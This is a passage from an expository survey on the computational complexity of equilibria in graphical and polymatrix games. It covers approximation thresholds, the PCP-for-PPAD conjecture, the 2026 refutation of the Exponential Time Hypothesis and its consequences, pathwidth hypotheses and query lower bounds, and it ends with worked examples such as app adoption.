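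Consider any mixed strategies for $H$. If, in some round, nearly all the weight is on profiles with almost the highest score, that round yields an approximate equilibrium of $G$. Otherwise, a player could submit a top-scoring profile for every round and expect a payoff close to 1. Since the average payoff is close to 0, the players could gain nearly 1 on average, so these strategies aren't an approximate equilibrium even at a high tolerance. The number of players in $H$ depends on the tolerances but not on the number of actions in $G$, which keeps the tables polynomial in size.

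### Payoffs that add up

Polymatrix games allow much better approximations. When each player has two actions, a simple algorithm achieves an approximation of 1/5. Every player starts by tossing a coin to choose between the actions. Whenever a coin-tosser's two actions differ in expected payoff by more than 0.4, that player switches permanently to the better one. The algorithm stops when no such player remains, after at most one switch per player.

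The remaining coin-tossers can gain at most 0.2, half of 0.4. For the other players, the difference between the two actions may have changed since they switched, because some of their neighbours stopped tossing coins afterwards. The difference can never exceed 1, so if it was 0.4 when a player switched, the neighbours still tossing coins could have raised it by at most 0.6. In a polymatrix game each neighbour contributes a separate amount, and going from a coin toss to one action changes the difference by as much as going to the other, in the opposite direction. So they could also have lowered it by at most 0.6, to −0.2, and the player can gain at most 0.2 by switching back.

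If the cut-off is 1/3 instead of 0.4, a difference of 1/3 can fall to −1/3 at worst, so the result is a well-supported equilibrium with a tolerance of 1/3, which is optimal.

Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, improved 1/5 to $(3-\sqrt5)/4\approx0.191$. One can get this number by having the players who switch play their better action with probability 0.809 instead of 1, and setting the cut-off at 0.382. At the cut-off, a player's coin-tossing neighbours could change the difference by at most 0.618 if they played pure actions. But when they switch they go only 61.8% of the way from a coin toss to a pure action, so they can reduce the difference by at most $0.618^2\approx0.382$, and the player's preference never reverses. Players who have switched lose at most 0.191, since they play the worse action with probability 0.191. Coin-tossers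 lose at most half of 0.382, which is also 0.191.

None of this works with local tables. Suppose a player has ten neighbours. Action 1 pays 1 and action 0 pays 0, unless the neighbours play one particular combination, which swaps the two payoffs. If each neighbour chooses between two actions with equal probability, that combination has a probability of 1/1,024, so the expected payoff of action 1 is higher by 0.998. If the neighbours then settle on that combination, the payoff of action 1 is lower by 1. A polymatrix payoff can't contain such an exception, because each neighbour's effect on it doesn't depend on what the others do.

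For the same reason, polymatrix players can't be told to respond to the majority of a group or to check whether all five copiers play 1. One can still build the gates of Pure-Circuit at a tolerance of 1/12. It is convenient to use NOR, the opposite of OR, and to count a player as 0 if they play 1 at most 11% of the time and as 1 if they do so at least 89% of the time:

| Output of | Payoff for playing 0 | Payoff for playing 1 |
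|---|---|---|
| NOT | 1 if the input plays 1 | 1 if the input plays 0 |
| NOR | 0.5 for each input that plays 1 | 0.19 for each input that plays 0 |
| PURIFY, first output | 1 if the input plays 0 | 0.4 if the input plays 1 |
| PURIFY, second output | 0.4 if the input plays 0 | 1 if the input plays 1 |

A player who would lose $D$ by choosing the wrong action can choose it with probability at most $1/(12D)$. At a NOR gate whose inputs determine the output, $D$ is at least 0.228, so the output player can be wrong up to 37% of the time, which is too often for the next gate. A series of NOT gates reduces this error. If the input of a NOT gate is wrong with probability $x$, then $D$ is at least $1-2x$, so the output is wrong with probability at most $1/(12(1-2x))$. Starting from 37%, six NOT gates lower this bound to 32%, 23%, 16%, 12%, 11.0% and 10.7%.

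PURIFY works similarly. If its input plays 1 at most half the time, the first output prefers 0 by at least 0.3. Otherwise, the second output prefers 1 by at least 0.3. Six NOT gates then clean up that output too.

There is still a gap between 1/12, or about 0.083, and 0.191.

### The exact threshold for generalised circuits

Deligkas, Fearnley, Hollender and Melissourgos also used Pure-Circuit to show that the generalised circuit problem is PPAD-hard for every $\varepsilon<1/10$. When $\varepsilon=1/2$, setting every variable to ½ satisfies every gate, but no polynomial-time algorithm was known for any smaller constant. In October 2026, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos showed that the problem is PPAD-complete for every constant $\varepsilon<1/6$ and solvable in polynomial time for every constant $\varepsilon\ge1/6$.

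The hardness proof builds PURIFY from twelve gates that subtract, compare and compute OR, plus a shared constant. Each subtraction adds an error of up to $\varepsilon$, and the tightest step compares a number that may be as low as $1-3\varepsilon$ with one that may be as high as $2\varepsilon$. A comparison gate is only reliable if its inputs differ by more than $\varepsilon$, so $1-5\varepsilon$ must exceed $\varepsilon$, which gives the bound $\varepsilon < 1/6$.

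The algorithm for $\varepsilon=1/6$ gives each variable one of the values 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 and 5/6. Every number between 0 and 1 is within 1/6 of one of these. All variables start at 1/3, which stands for "undecided", and the algorithm updates the outputs of gates as their inputs change. These updates could cycle forever. Subtraction is awkward because its output may need to go down and later up. For example, if $z=x-y$, then $z$ can drop to 1/6, return to 1/3 when $x$ turns out to be high, and rise to 1/2 when $y$ turns out to be low.

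Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos therefore keep track of seven labels instead of four values. Two labels can share a value but differ in how much the algorithm has determined about the variable. A variable's label can change at most three times, always towards more information. Comparison gates don't fit this scheme, so the algorithm fixes their output the first time their inputs require one. A short case analysis shows that later updates never require the opposite output, so the algorithm finishes in time linear in the size of the circuit.

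An algorithm for 1/6 doesn't automatically work for larger tolerances. Suppose a NOT gate has input 0.18 and output 0.5. At $\varepsilon=1/6$ this is allowed, because 0.18 is too high to count as a 0, so the gate can output anything. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, an input of 0.18 counts as a 0, so the output must be at least 0.8. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos use the same rules up to 1/3 and a variation from 1/3 to 1/2.

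Generalised circuits are easy to solve once the tolerance reaches 1/6, so a hardness proof for games that reduces from them must use a circuit tolerance below 1/6. Proving the thresholds of ½ and 1 for games with local payoff tables required a reduction directly from Pure-Circuit.

### Leaving some players discontented

All these results require every player to be nearly content. A *weak approximate equilibrium* has two tolerances: at most a fraction $\delta$ of the players can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, and it doesn't matter how much those players could gain. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein introduced the idea in 2016 in a paper called *Can Almost Everybody Be Almost Happy?*

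They also stated the corresponding conjecture about circuits, *PCP for PPAD*, that for some constants $\varepsilon,\delta>0$ it is PPAD-hard to find values that satisfy, to within $\varepsilon$, all but a fraction $\delta$ of the gates of a generalised circuit. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) uses a version in which each variable is an input at most twice, so that no single variable can directly affect a large part of the circuit.

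The name refers to the PCP theorem of the early 1990s, about *probabilistically checkable proofs*. It implies that, for some constant $\delta > 0$, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a fraction $\delta$ of the clauses. In the usual proofs, a checker reads a few random places in a solution written in an error-correcting code, and rejects the text if it turns out to be far from any valid codeword. Rubinstein explains that this is a problem for PPAD, where a solution always exists and it isn't clear what rejecting would mean.

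Rubinstein got around this for succinct games, whose payoffs are computed by circuits. In the usual construction, a path runs through a high-dimensional cube, and consecutive points are neighbours on the grid, which differ in very few coordinates. The function therefore moves a point noticeably in only a few coordinates, and if a small fraction of coordinates may be ignored, almost any point counts as an approximate fixed point. Rubinstein replaced the points with codewords that differ in a constant fraction of their coordinates. The function then moves a large share of the coordinates everywhere except near the ends of paths. Points far from any codeword pose no problem either, because the function can move them all in the same default direction.

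Finding a weak approximate equilibrium is therefore PPAD-hard, for some constants $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, in succinct games with two actions per player. The proof doesn't depend on any conjecture, but it does require the succinct format, where a player's payoff circuit can read everyone's actions and decode the whole codeword at once. With local tables, many players have to share the decoding, and a few players in the wrong places who could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching strategies could make it fail for the rest.

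The conjecture is true if and only if weak approximate equilibria of polymatrix games are PPAD-hard to find. Deng and colleagues report that Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein showed that if the conjecture is true, these equilibria are PPAD-hard to find even when each player has only two actions and three neighbours. The converse also holds, because a polymatrix game that is hard in this sense would yield a hard circuit.

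For several years the conjecture had few uses, and hardness proofs based on it might not have needed it. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) then gave a problem whose hardness does depend on it. In a Fisher market, buyers with fixed budgets divide up a set of goods, and the task is to find prices at which all goods sell and every buyer gets a bundle at least $1-\delta$ times as good as the best they could afford. For a broad class of such markets, this is PPAD-hard for some constant $\delta$ if and only if the conjecture is true. The paper also showed that the conjecture is equivalent to a version for Pure-Circuit in which a small fraction of the gates may fail.

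### The proof of the conjecture

An internal OpenAI model proved the conjecture in 2026. The preprint, *The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture: A quasilinear reduction*, was part of the large release that OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced on 6 October. (OpenAI formalised some of the release's results in Lean, but not all of them, according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the papers on theoretical computer science and related fields.)

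The reduction is "quasilinear" because it turns an instance of end of the line of size $M$ into a generalised circuit whose number of gates is about $M$ times a fixed power of $\log M$. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein originally stated their conjecture in this form. Any polynomial size would be enough to prove PPAD-hardness, but a nearly linear size also allows conclusions about running time. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) notes that a quasilinear reduction was already known for circuits in which every gate has to work. The new reduction still works if a constant fraction of the gates fail.

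It is therefore PPAD-hard, for some constants $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, to find a weak approximate equilibrium of a two-action polymatrix game with three neighbours per player. The same is true in graphical normal form, because a player with three neighbours needs a local table of only 16 entries. This extends Rubinstein's result from payoffs given by circuits to payoffs given by small tables.

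### How many players can be content?

Nobody has yet proved hardness for an explicit value of $\delta$, but Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos show that $\delta$ can't be very large in some cases. They consider polymatrix games and games with local tables in which the number of actions is fixed and each player's payoff depends on at most two others, though a player may affect any number of others. For these games, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a profile in which at least a fraction $3/4-o(1)$ of the players are content, where $o(1)$ goes to zero as the number of players grows. These players use only exact best replies in polymatrix games, and replies within any fixed tolerance of the best in games with local tables.

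The method breaks loops of influence by not requiring some players to play a best reply. Suppose a thousand players stand in a ring and each is affected only by the previous one. We can fix one player's action arbitrarily, let the next player choose a best reply to it, and continue around the ring. Every player except possibly the first is then playing a best reply.

In a more complicated network, it isn't necessary to break every loop. It is enough if the remaining players fall into small clusters, such that players in different clusters never affect each other in both directions, even indirectly. An algorithm can then deal with the clusters one after another. When it reaches a cluster, the strategies of everyone outside who affects it are already fixed, so what remains is a small game, which it can solve by exhaustive search. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos prove that to get clusters of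 at most $\lambda$ players out of $n$, one has to sacrifice no more than

$$\frac{n_2}{4}+\frac{4n}{\lambda+1}$$

players, where $n_2$ is the number of players whom two others affect.

The search takes time exponential in $\lambda$, so if it is to stay polynomial, $\lambda$ can grow only as fast as $\log n$, and the second term shrinks slowly. With a million players and clusters of at most 20, the formula guarantees that 56% of players are content. Guaranteeing 74% would require allowing clusters of 399. By comparison, random choices make at least half of the players content on average in any two-action game, whatever its format.

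The same decomposition limits the conjecture's constants for circuits. Let $N_2$ be the number of gates that combine two different variables, and $N_1$ the number of other gates, not counting constants. The decomposition leaves about $N_2/4$ gates unsatisfied. Setting all variables except the constants to zero violates at most $N_1$ gates, because it satisfies every gate that combines two different variables (for example, $0+0=0$). The better of the two methods does worst when four-fifths of the gates combine two different variables, and each method then fails on one-fifth of all gates. Satisfying all but a fraction $\delta$ of the gates is therefore easy for every constant $\delta>1/5$.

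For Pure-Circuit with each node used as an input exactly once, the corresponding limit is 1/8. A PURIFY gate turns one node into two and an OR gate turns two into one, so the circuit must have as many PURIFY gates as OR gates. At most half of the gates therefore have two inputs, and the decomposition sacrifices about a quarter of those.

These guarantees depend on the limits on the numbers of neighbours and actions. The reduction by Deng and colleagues also works for weak approximate equilibria, for any constant $\delta<1$. If players can have many actions and a large enough fixed number of neighbours, then under the same assumption about end of the line, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a profile in which even 1% of the players are within 0.99 of their best reply.

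## How much running time do these problems need?

NP-completeness and PPAD-completeness do not determine how many steps an algorithm needs. With $n=100$, a running time of $2^n$ means about $10^{30}$ steps, while $2^{\sqrt n}$ means 1,024. Neither running time is polynomial, and NP-complete problems can have either kind. For example, satisfiability remains NP-complete when one can draw the network of variables and clauses on paper without any lines crossing, but solving these formulas takes only $2^{O(\sqrt n)}$ steps.

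### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH) in 1999 for 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem with at most three variables per clause. It states that, for some constant $c>0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case. A stronger version, SETH, concerns $k$-SAT, which allows up to $k$ variables per clause. It states that for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a $k$ for which no algorithm solves every instance of $k$-SAT within $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ steps. This would mean that, for large $k$, no algorithm is much faster in the worst case than trying all $2^n$ assignments.

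Reductions carry such bounds over to games. Gottlob and colleagues' hardness proof for local tables creates one player per variable and one per clause. Each variable occurs in at most three clauses, so a formula with $n$ variables becomes a game with at most $4n$ players. ETH therefore implied that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists takes exponential time, even with three neighbours and three actions per player. (ETH for general 3-SAT formulas implies the same bound for formulas with at most three occurrences per variable.)

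On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted ETH. As the blog Computational Complexity explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm works for $k$-SAT with any fixed $k$. It finds out whether a formula has a solution, and can even count them. If there are $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, the number of steps is at most a polynomial in $n+m$ multiplied by

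$$2^{O\left(\frac{n\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right)}.$$

The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so for every $c > 0$ the running time is below $2^{cn}$ once $n$ is large enough. SETH is false too, because it implies ETH. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found another such algorithm on 16 October, without human input. Both results have Lean proofs.

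*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of OpenAI's method with a small example. The clauses "$X$ or $Y$" and "$Y$ or $Z$" are both true in five of the eight settings of the variables. One can count these solutions by scoring each clause 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, multiplying the two scores in each setting, and adding up the eight products. This is slow for large formulas because the clauses share variables, so one can't deal with them separately.

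If we replace $Y$ in the second clause with the blend $(1-T)Y+TZ$, the sum becomes $5-2T$. At $T=0$, this is the number we want. At $T=1$, the second clause contains only $Z$, so the formula splits into two independent parts with three solutions and one solution, and the sum is $3\times1=3$. Because the sum is linear in $T$, we can use its value of 3 and slope of −2 at $T=1$ to recover its value of 5 at $T=0$.

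In larger formulas, the sum is a polynomial of higher degree in $T$. The algorithm computes the polynomial's value and derivatives at several points where the formula almost splits into small groups, then reconstructs the polynomial and evaluates it at $T=0$. OpenAI's tightest bounds come from a different method based on networks of small tables. If the number of clauses is at most a constant times $n$, that method reduces the exponent to $O(n/\sqrt{\log n})$.

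### From formulas back to games

The consequence for graphical games doesn't seem to be in print, but it is short. Suppose every player has two actions and a local table. Represent each player's action by a true-or-false variable. For every combination in which a player's action is not a best reply, add a clause that forbids this combination. In FRIENDS, let each variable be true if the person goes to the film:

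| Player | Clauses |
|---|---|
| Frank | $F$ or not $P$ or not $R$; not $F$ or $P$ or $R$ |
| Pauline | $P$ or not $F$; not $P$ or $F$ |
| Robert | $R$ or $F$; not $R$ or not $F$ |
| Mary | $M$ or not $R$; not $M$ or $R$ |

Frank's first clause, for example, rules out his being at the opera while Pauline and Robert are both at the film. George has no clauses because he is always content. The formula's four solutions are the game's four pure equilibria.

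With more actions, each player needs several variables. Three actions take two bits, so a game with $n$ players, three actions and three neighbours becomes a formula with $2n$ variables, at most eight variables per clause, and at most $82n$ clauses: 81 per player for the table, plus one to exclude the unused fourth code. In general, if the numbers of neighbours and actions have fixed limits, the number of variables per clause is fixed and the number of clauses is proportional to $n$. The sharper bound then applies, and one can decide whether a pure equilibrium exists in time

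$$2^{O(n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The algorithm also counts the equilibria. We can find one by fixing the variables one at a time, each time keeping a value that leaves at least one solution.

The same argument works for approximate mixed equilibria if we restrict players to a grid of probabilities. With two actions, three neighbours and a tolerance of 0.1, multiples of 1/80 are fine enough. Each player then has 81 possible strategies, which take seven bits to encode, so each clause involves at most 28 variables for the player and its three neighbours. A table has $81^4$, or about 43 million, combinations of strategies to check, and this number doesn't depend on $n$. Finding an approximate mixed equilibrium at a fixed tolerance therefore also takes $2^{O(n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps.

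Both derivations need the limit on actions. If each of $n$ players has $n$ actions, encoding their choices takes about $n\log_2 n$ bits, and the clauses get longer as $n$ grows. Even if the bound still applied, its exponent would be larger than $n$. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for several graph problems whose natural encodings use about $n\log n$ variables.

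The argument also depends on the payoffs being in local tables. If programs compute them, a formula can still check a profile, but it needs variables for the programs' intermediate steps. If 1,000 players have payoff programs that each run for 1,000 steps, the formula has about a million variables, while trying all profiles takes only $2^{1000}$ tests. The new algorithm helps only if the total number of steps is barely larger than the number of players, as in a star whose central player evaluates a 3-SAT formula of length proportional to $n$. *Computational Complexity* makes the same point about other NP problems. For example, the best algorithm for the travelling salesman problem still takes roughly $2^n$ steps, because translating the problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

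### When the algorithm starts to help

The $O$ in the exponent hides a constant that OpenAI's paper doesn't state. If the constant were 10 and the number of clauses proportional to $n$, the bound would fall below $2^n$ only for $n>e^{100}\approx10^{43}$. Dias and Lima traced the actual constants through the proof and found that, for formulas of this kind, the guaranteed running time is below $2^n$ only when the number of variables and clauses exceeds $2^{10^9}$.

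Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, looked at what the algorithm actually does, because a guarantee can be pessimistic. Even the version with the best bound searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. A two-action game with three neighbours per player gives at most eight clauses per player, so any such game with fewer than $2^{131067}$ players is below this threshold.

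The refutation therefore changes what theorists can prove about pure equilibria, but it doesn't make any real game easier to solve.

### Lower bounds that lost their assumption

The new algorithm beats the $2^{cn}$ lower bound for pure equilibria in games with few neighbours, so that bound is false, but a slightly weaker one may still be true. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the *Satisfiability Hypothesis*, which Stearns and Hunt published in 1990. It states that no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length $L$ in $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps, for any $\varepsilon>0$. The new algorithm is consistent with this hypothesis because it divides the exponent by only $\sqrt{\log n}$, which grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of $n$.

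Brunner and colleagues prove that the Satisfiability Hypothesis is equivalent to the same statement about 3-SAT with the number of variables $n$ in place of the length $L$. They also show that, under the hypothesis, a problem can't be solved in $2^{O(N^{1/b-\varepsilon})}$ steps on instances of size $N$ if a polynomial-time reduction turns 3-SAT formulas with $s$ variables and clauses into instances of size about $s^b$. Gottlob and colleagues' reduction has $b=1$, so under the hypothesis, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists takes more than, for example, $2^{n^{0.99}}$ steps, even with three neighbours and three actions. This leaves only a narrow gap below the upper bound of $2^{O(n/\sqrt{\log n})}$.

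Bounds for networks with a small vertex cover lost some precision too. Lampis and Lu reduced the problem of finding a clique of size $k$ to a two-action game with a vertex cover of at most $3k^2$ players. ETH implied that finding the clique takes $n^{\Omega(k)}$ steps, so the exponent in the game's running time had to grow at least as fast as the square root of the cover's size. Without ETH, the reduction still shows that the exponent has to grow if FPT ≠ W[1], but not how fast.

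### ETH for PPAD

For mixed equilibria, theorists use a separate conjecture, *ETH for PPAD*, which states that solving an end of the line instance of length $M$ takes $2^{\tilde\Omega(M)}$ steps. The tilde allows the exponent to be smaller than $M$ by a factor of any fixed power of $\log M$, so an algorithm that takes $2^{M/(\log M)^5}$ steps would not refute the conjecture. Deng and colleagues' hardness result for tolerances close to 1 relies on this kind of assumption.

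The refutation of ETH does not refute ETH for PPAD, but only because the conjectured lower bound, $2^{\tilde{\Omega}(M)}$, ignores logarithmic factors in the exponent. A string $x$ is a solution to end of the line if it passes a simple test that runs each of the two circuits twice. One can write this test as a 3-SAT formula with one variable per gate and a few clauses to make each gate compute correctly. The new 3-SAT algorithm therefore solves end of the line in $2^{O(M/\sqrt{\log M})}$ steps, so a version of the conjecture with $2^{\Omega(M)}$ would be false.

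Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, states a version of the conjecture directly for games. It concerns polymatrix games with $m$ players on each of two sides, where each player has two actions and at most three neighbours, all on the other side. The conjecture is that, for some constants $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, finding a weak approximate equilibrium in these games takes $2^{\tilde\Omega(m)}$ steps. The tilde is necessary here too, because the grid argument gives an algorithm that takes $2^{O(m/\sqrt{\log m})}$ steps.

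When Golowich's paper appeared in September 2026, this conjecture followed from two assumptions, ETH for PPAD and the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. OpenAI published its proof of the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture a month later, so ETH for PPAD is now the only assumption needed.

Golowich uses the conjecture to study two-player games with $N$ actions each. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta had shown that such a game always has an approximate equilibrium in which each player mixes evenly over a list of $O(\log N/\varepsilon^2)$ actions. Trying all lists takes $N^{O(\log N/\varepsilon^2)}$ steps. Rubinstein proved in 2016 that this is close to optimal for some constant $\varepsilon$ if ETH for PPAD is true. When $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $N$ grows, earlier techniques gave only a lower bound of about $N^{\log N/\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the exponents in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor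 of 100.

In the earlier techniques, each of the two players represents one side of the polymatrix game. With each action, a player picks a block of $t$ of the $m$ players on its side and an action for each of them, so each block requires about $2^t$ actions. Two random blocks have only about $t^2/m$ lines between them, which is 1/100 when $m=10{,}000$ and $t=10$. The payoffs that matter shrink by the same factor, and the tolerance has to be small enough to detect them.

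Golowich makes one player's blocks much larger, with $h=1{,}000$ members, so that $t\cdot h=m$ and two blocks have about one line between them. Listing all $2^{1000}$ combinations for a large block would take too many actions. Golowich instead picks a much smaller set of combinations, roughly $2^t$ up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. By mixing over this set, the player can still give every member of the block any probability close enough to ½. The payoffs now shrink by a factor proportional to $t/\sqrt m$, which is 1/10 in the example. Since $\log N$ is roughly $t$, a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ allows $m$ to be about $(\log N/\varepsilon)^2$, and $2^m$ is then about $N^{\log N/\varepsilon^2}$. This matches the algorithm up to an exponent of $1-o(1)$. (Golowich generated the paper's results with the help of GPT-5.6.)

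The paper's other theorem, about a problem called free games, assumed ETH. But its proof needs ETH only to rule out algorithms that solve a related constraint problem in $2^{O(m^{1-\eta})}$ steps, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis should be enough for that.

### Can the pathwidth algorithm be improved?

Lampis and Lu's algorithm for pure equilibria on networks of pathwidth $p$ takes $m^{\lfloor\Delta/2+1\rfloor p}$ steps, up to a polynomial factor, where $m$ is now the number of actions and $\Delta$ is the largest number of neighbours any player has. With two actions and at most three neighbours per player, this is $4^p$. Whether $3.99^p$ is possible depends on a hypothesis that Lampis (2024) introduced in *The Primal Pathwidth SETH*.

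The hypothesis, *pw-SETH*, concerns 3-SAT formulas whose variables form a network of pathwidth $p$, with a line between any two variables that share a clause. Dynamic programming solves such a formula in $2^p$ steps, times a polynomial factor. According to pw-SETH, no algorithm can reduce $2^p$ to $(2-\varepsilon)^p$ for any $\varepsilon>0$. Lampis proved that, for many other problems, the standard algorithm is optimal if and only if pw-SETH is true. For instance, if one could colour networks with three colours in $2.99^p$ steps, one could also beat the standard algorithm for finding the smallest set of points such that every other point is adjacent to at least one of them.

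Lampis and Lu added graphical games to this list. They proved that the following statements are equivalent:

- pw-SETH is false.
- For some odd $\Delta\ge3$, some number of actions $m\ge2$ and some $\varepsilon>0$, one can decide whether a pure equilibrium exists in $(m-\varepsilon)^{\lfloor\Delta/2+1\rfloor p}$ steps, times a polynomial.
- For some $m\ge2$ and $\varepsilon>0$, one can do so in $(m-\varepsilon)^q$ steps, times a polynomial, where $q$ is the largest number of arrows that cross any gap when the players stand in a line.

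One direction follows almost immediately. The algorithms translate the game into a constraint problem and solve that by dynamic programming, so a faster method for the constraint problem also solves the games faster. For the other direction, Lampis and Lu translate constraint problems into games without increasing the width.

The upper and lower bounds for treewidth $w$ still don't match. When each player has two actions and three neighbours, the algorithm takes $8^w$ steps, but the lower bound for pathwidth rules out only algorithms faster than $4^w$.

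SETH implies pw-SETH, because a formula's pathwidth is always smaller than its number of variables. But refuting SETH doesn't refute pw-SETH. For a formula with a million variables and a pathwidth of 1,000, dynamic programming needs about $2^{1000}$ steps, while the new algorithm's bound would be about $2^{269{,}000}$ even with a hidden constant of 1. To refute pw-SETH, an algorithm has to exploit low pathwidth better than dynamic programming does.

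Since October, however, there have been fewer reasons to believe pw-SETH. Lampis had also derived it from the Set Cover Conjecture, which has no known connection to SETH, and from a conjecture about finding orthogonal vectors. The refutation of SETH leaves both conjectures open. But in November, *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (2026) refuted the Max-$k$-SAT Hypothesis, which states that finding a setting of the variables that satisfies as many clauses as possible takes about $2^n$ steps. That hypothesis would also have implied pw-SETH, because Lampis showed that pw-SETH is equivalent to its variant for maximising the number of satisfied clauses.

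A weaker hypothesis, *tw-SETH*, replaces pathwidth with treewidth. *k-SUM Hardness Implies Treewidth-SETH* (Lampis, 2025) derives tw-SETH from the conjectured difficulty of choosing numbers that sum to zero, one from each of $k$ lists. This result does not support pw-SETH, because pw-SETH implies tw-SETH but not the reverse. As of early December 2026, pw-SETH appears to be open.

### Counting queries instead of steps

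If an algorithm can only query payoffs through a black box, some exponential lower bounds hold without any unproven assumption. A simple example for pure equilibria is the star with a formula at its centre, with the formula replaced by an arbitrary function of the $n$ leaves' choices. The game has a pure equilibrium exactly when some setting of those choices makes the function true. An algorithm that has seen only false values can't rule out a true value among the remaining settings, so it may need all $2^n$ queries. A randomized algorithm still needs about half that many to find a single hidden setting with probability ½.

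Finding a mixed equilibrium of this star takes only one evaluation of the function, so bounds for mixed equilibria need more elaborate games, and researchers proved them in stages. In work first published in 2013, Hart and Nisan studied correlated equilibria, which include all mixed equilibria. They proved that a deterministic algorithm needs exponentially many queries to find even an approximate correlated equilibrium, and that a randomised algorithm needs exponentially many to find an exact one. A randomised algorithm can find an approximate correlated equilibrium with polynomially many queries by having the players adjust their actions according to regret.

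This doesn't contradict Jiang and Leyton-Brown's polynomial-time algorithm for exact correlated equilibria, because their algorithm uses expected payoffs under mixed strategies, whereas Hart and Nisan allow queries only about pure profiles.

Finding a mixed equilibrium can take exponentially many queries even if the algorithm is randomised and the equilibrium only has to be approximate. Babichenko proved this in 2014 for well-supported approximate equilibria, at some constant tolerance, in games with $n$ players and two actions each. In 2016 Rubinstein extended the result to ordinary approximate equilibria, and even to weak ones, with a lower bound of $2^{\Omega(n)}$.

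These bounds count only the payoff queries an algorithm must make. An algorithm that has the payoff program can read it instead, so the bounds don't limit its running time. If P were equal to NP, such an algorithm could find an approximate equilibrium of a two-action game in polynomial time at any constant tolerance, because sampling is enough to check a candidate. A proof that reading the program doesn't help would therefore prove that P ≠ NP.

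These bounds also do not apply to games in which each player has few neighbours, because a modest number of queries reveals every local table. The remaining work is computation, and every known lower bound on its running time depends on an unproved assumption.

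## What do the results say about a large game one wants to solve?

Any particular game belongs to many families at once, and a hard family can contain easy ones, so someone with a game to solve should look for an easy family that includes it. Five questions help with this:

- Which kind of equilibrium is wanted? A pure one may not exist. An approximate mixed one always does, and an exact one can be much harder to find. If the players would follow a mediator's recommendations, a correlated equilibrium is usually the easiest to compute.
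- How are the payoffs written? If the description doesn't list the actions, even checking a pure equilibrium can be hard, unless there is a quick way to find a best reply.
- How many neighbours do players have? With two actions each, local tables are still manageable for a dozen neighbours, but not for 40.
- How tree-like is the network? The running times of Lampis and Lu give an idea of what is feasible for pure equilibria. Mixed equilibria need much narrower networks. Eight players with two actions have 256 combinations of actions, but if each chooses from a grid of 81 probabilities, there are about $2\times10^{15}$ combinations.
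- Can expected payoffs be computed? If so, and the actions are listed, finding an approximate mixed equilibrium is in PPAD. If not, sampling still gives rough estimates.

The payoffs may also follow a pattern that matters more than the network. This is true of all three of the following games, which have 10,000 players each:

| | Adopting an app | Sharing lifts | Choosing a route |
|---|---|---|---|
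| Actions | install or not | stay at home, or drive and pick passengers | one per route |
| Whose choices affect a player | a few contacts | a few people who could offer a lift | everyone's |
| Short description | a threshold per player | the network, the number of seats and the cost of driving | a list of delays per road |
| Tree-like network | probably not | probably not | no |
| Expected payoffs | easy | easy | easy if the routes are listed |
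| Difficulty depends on | whether more users ever make the app less attractive | the number of seats | whether all drivers have the same start and destination |

### Adopting an app

In one such game, each person wants to install a messaging app if enough of their contacts have it. The network is sparse but probably has many overlapping cycles, so the algorithms for tree-like networks don't help. For arbitrary payoffs on such networks, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete.

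Here, however, another user never makes the app less attractive to anyone, a property economists call *strategic complements*. One can therefore start with no users and repeatedly let everyone who would gain from the app install it. Nobody will want to remove it later, because the number of users only goes up. *On Influence, Stable Behavior, and the Most Influential Individuals in Networks* (2013) explains that this process reaches a pure equilibrium in at most as many rounds as there are players.

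Starting with everyone using the app and letting people drop out also leads to an equilibrium, but it may be a different one. Suppose six people are in a row. The first installs the app in any case, the third installs it only if both neighbours have it, and the others need just one neighbour to have it. If nobody has the app at first, the first person installs it, then the second. The process stops there because the third also needs the fourth to have it. If all six have it, nobody wants to remove it. These two outcomes are the smallest and largest equilibria, and any other equilibrium must lie between them. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) describes a method by Echenique that finds all the pure equilibria by repeatedly adding one user to an equilibrium and letting the others respond.

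For 10,000 people, the process takes at most 10,000 rounds of 20,000 payoff calculations each. Because it only has to run the payoff programs, it works for games in general form with any number of neighbours.

The method fails if some players want to do the opposite of their neighbours. *Equilibria and learning dynamics in mixed network coordination/anti-coordination games* (2021) examines networks that mix such players with others who want to match their neighbours. One player of each kind is enough to produce matching pennies, so these networks may have no pure equilibrium.

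### Sharing lifts

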